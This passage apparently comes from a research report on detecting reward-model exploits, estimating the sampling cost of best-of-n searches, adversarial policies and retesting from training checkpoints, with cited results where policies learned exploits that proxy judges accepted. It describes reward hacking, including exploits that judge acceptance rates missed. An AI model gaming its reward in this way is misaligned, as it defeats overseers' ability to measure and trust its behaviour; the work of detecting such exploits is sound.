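A larger n helps find weaknesses that are only moderately rare. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested an OpenAssistant reward model on answers from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. On school mathematics, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. A test that stopped at a small n could have missed most of these declines.

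A developer has to sample 3 million answers for a 95% chance of finding an exploit that appears in one answer in a million. This takes about a week on one GPU at a fifth of a second per answer, the rate in the ensemble experiment by Coste and colleagues. If the exploit works on every prompt, the developer can spread the answers over 500 prompts. But a single exploit would then change the top-scoring answer for only one prompt and move the average accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, so someone has to read the top-scoring answers individually to find it.

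Sampling from several models produces behaviors that one policy rarely shows. Each extra model needs its own pool of answers, but all the reward models under test can share that pool. However, the policy might never discover an exploit that another model produces. The results of Lyu and colleagues make this a serious limitation, since the judge's acceptance rate alone missed half of the first exploits. A developer can check how rare an answer is without more sampling by running it once through the base policy, which gives the probability of its exact wording. This underestimates the exploit's total probability, because the same exploit may have many wordings.

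Developers can also test for suspected weaknesses by prompting the policy to produce them. When Wang, Hao and colleagues described the habits they had planted in the prompt, Qwen3-4B produced them 66% to 100% of the time. An adversarial policy like the one Bukharin and colleagues trained can find unsuspected weaknesses, but training it took about 192 GPU-hours. Its attacks transferred weakly or not at all between reward models, so each candidate reward model would need its own adversarial policy.

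Repeating best-of-n from intermediate checkpoints accounts more directly for how the policy changes during training. In the six-habit example, suppose training has made three habits universal and left the other three at 10%. The full exploit now has a one-in-a-thousand probability, and best-of-1,024 from that checkpoint would find it on 64% of prompts. Ordinary answers still average only 3.3 habits, so their gold reward might not yet show any damage.

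At the same rate of generation, such a test with 500 prompts takes about 29 GPU-hours per checkpoint, or about 2 with n = 64. Training takes more compute, since each candidate reward model needs its own run. Retesting is therefore more useful for monitoring one run than for choosing a reward model beforehand.

The evidence for retesting is indirect. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a similar routine without best-of-n, in which a proxy judge and a stronger gold judge both grade the current policy's answers every 20 training steps. Lyu and colleagues show why measurements from the base policy go out of date. In three of their additional runs, a second exploit replaced the first by step 300, even though its exposure before training was only 0.89 to 1.46. Once the first exploit filled most groups, only a pattern that the judge accepted even more often could become more common. The second exploit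 took hold 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first, so a developer who retested every 100 steps could have missed the change in two of the three runs.
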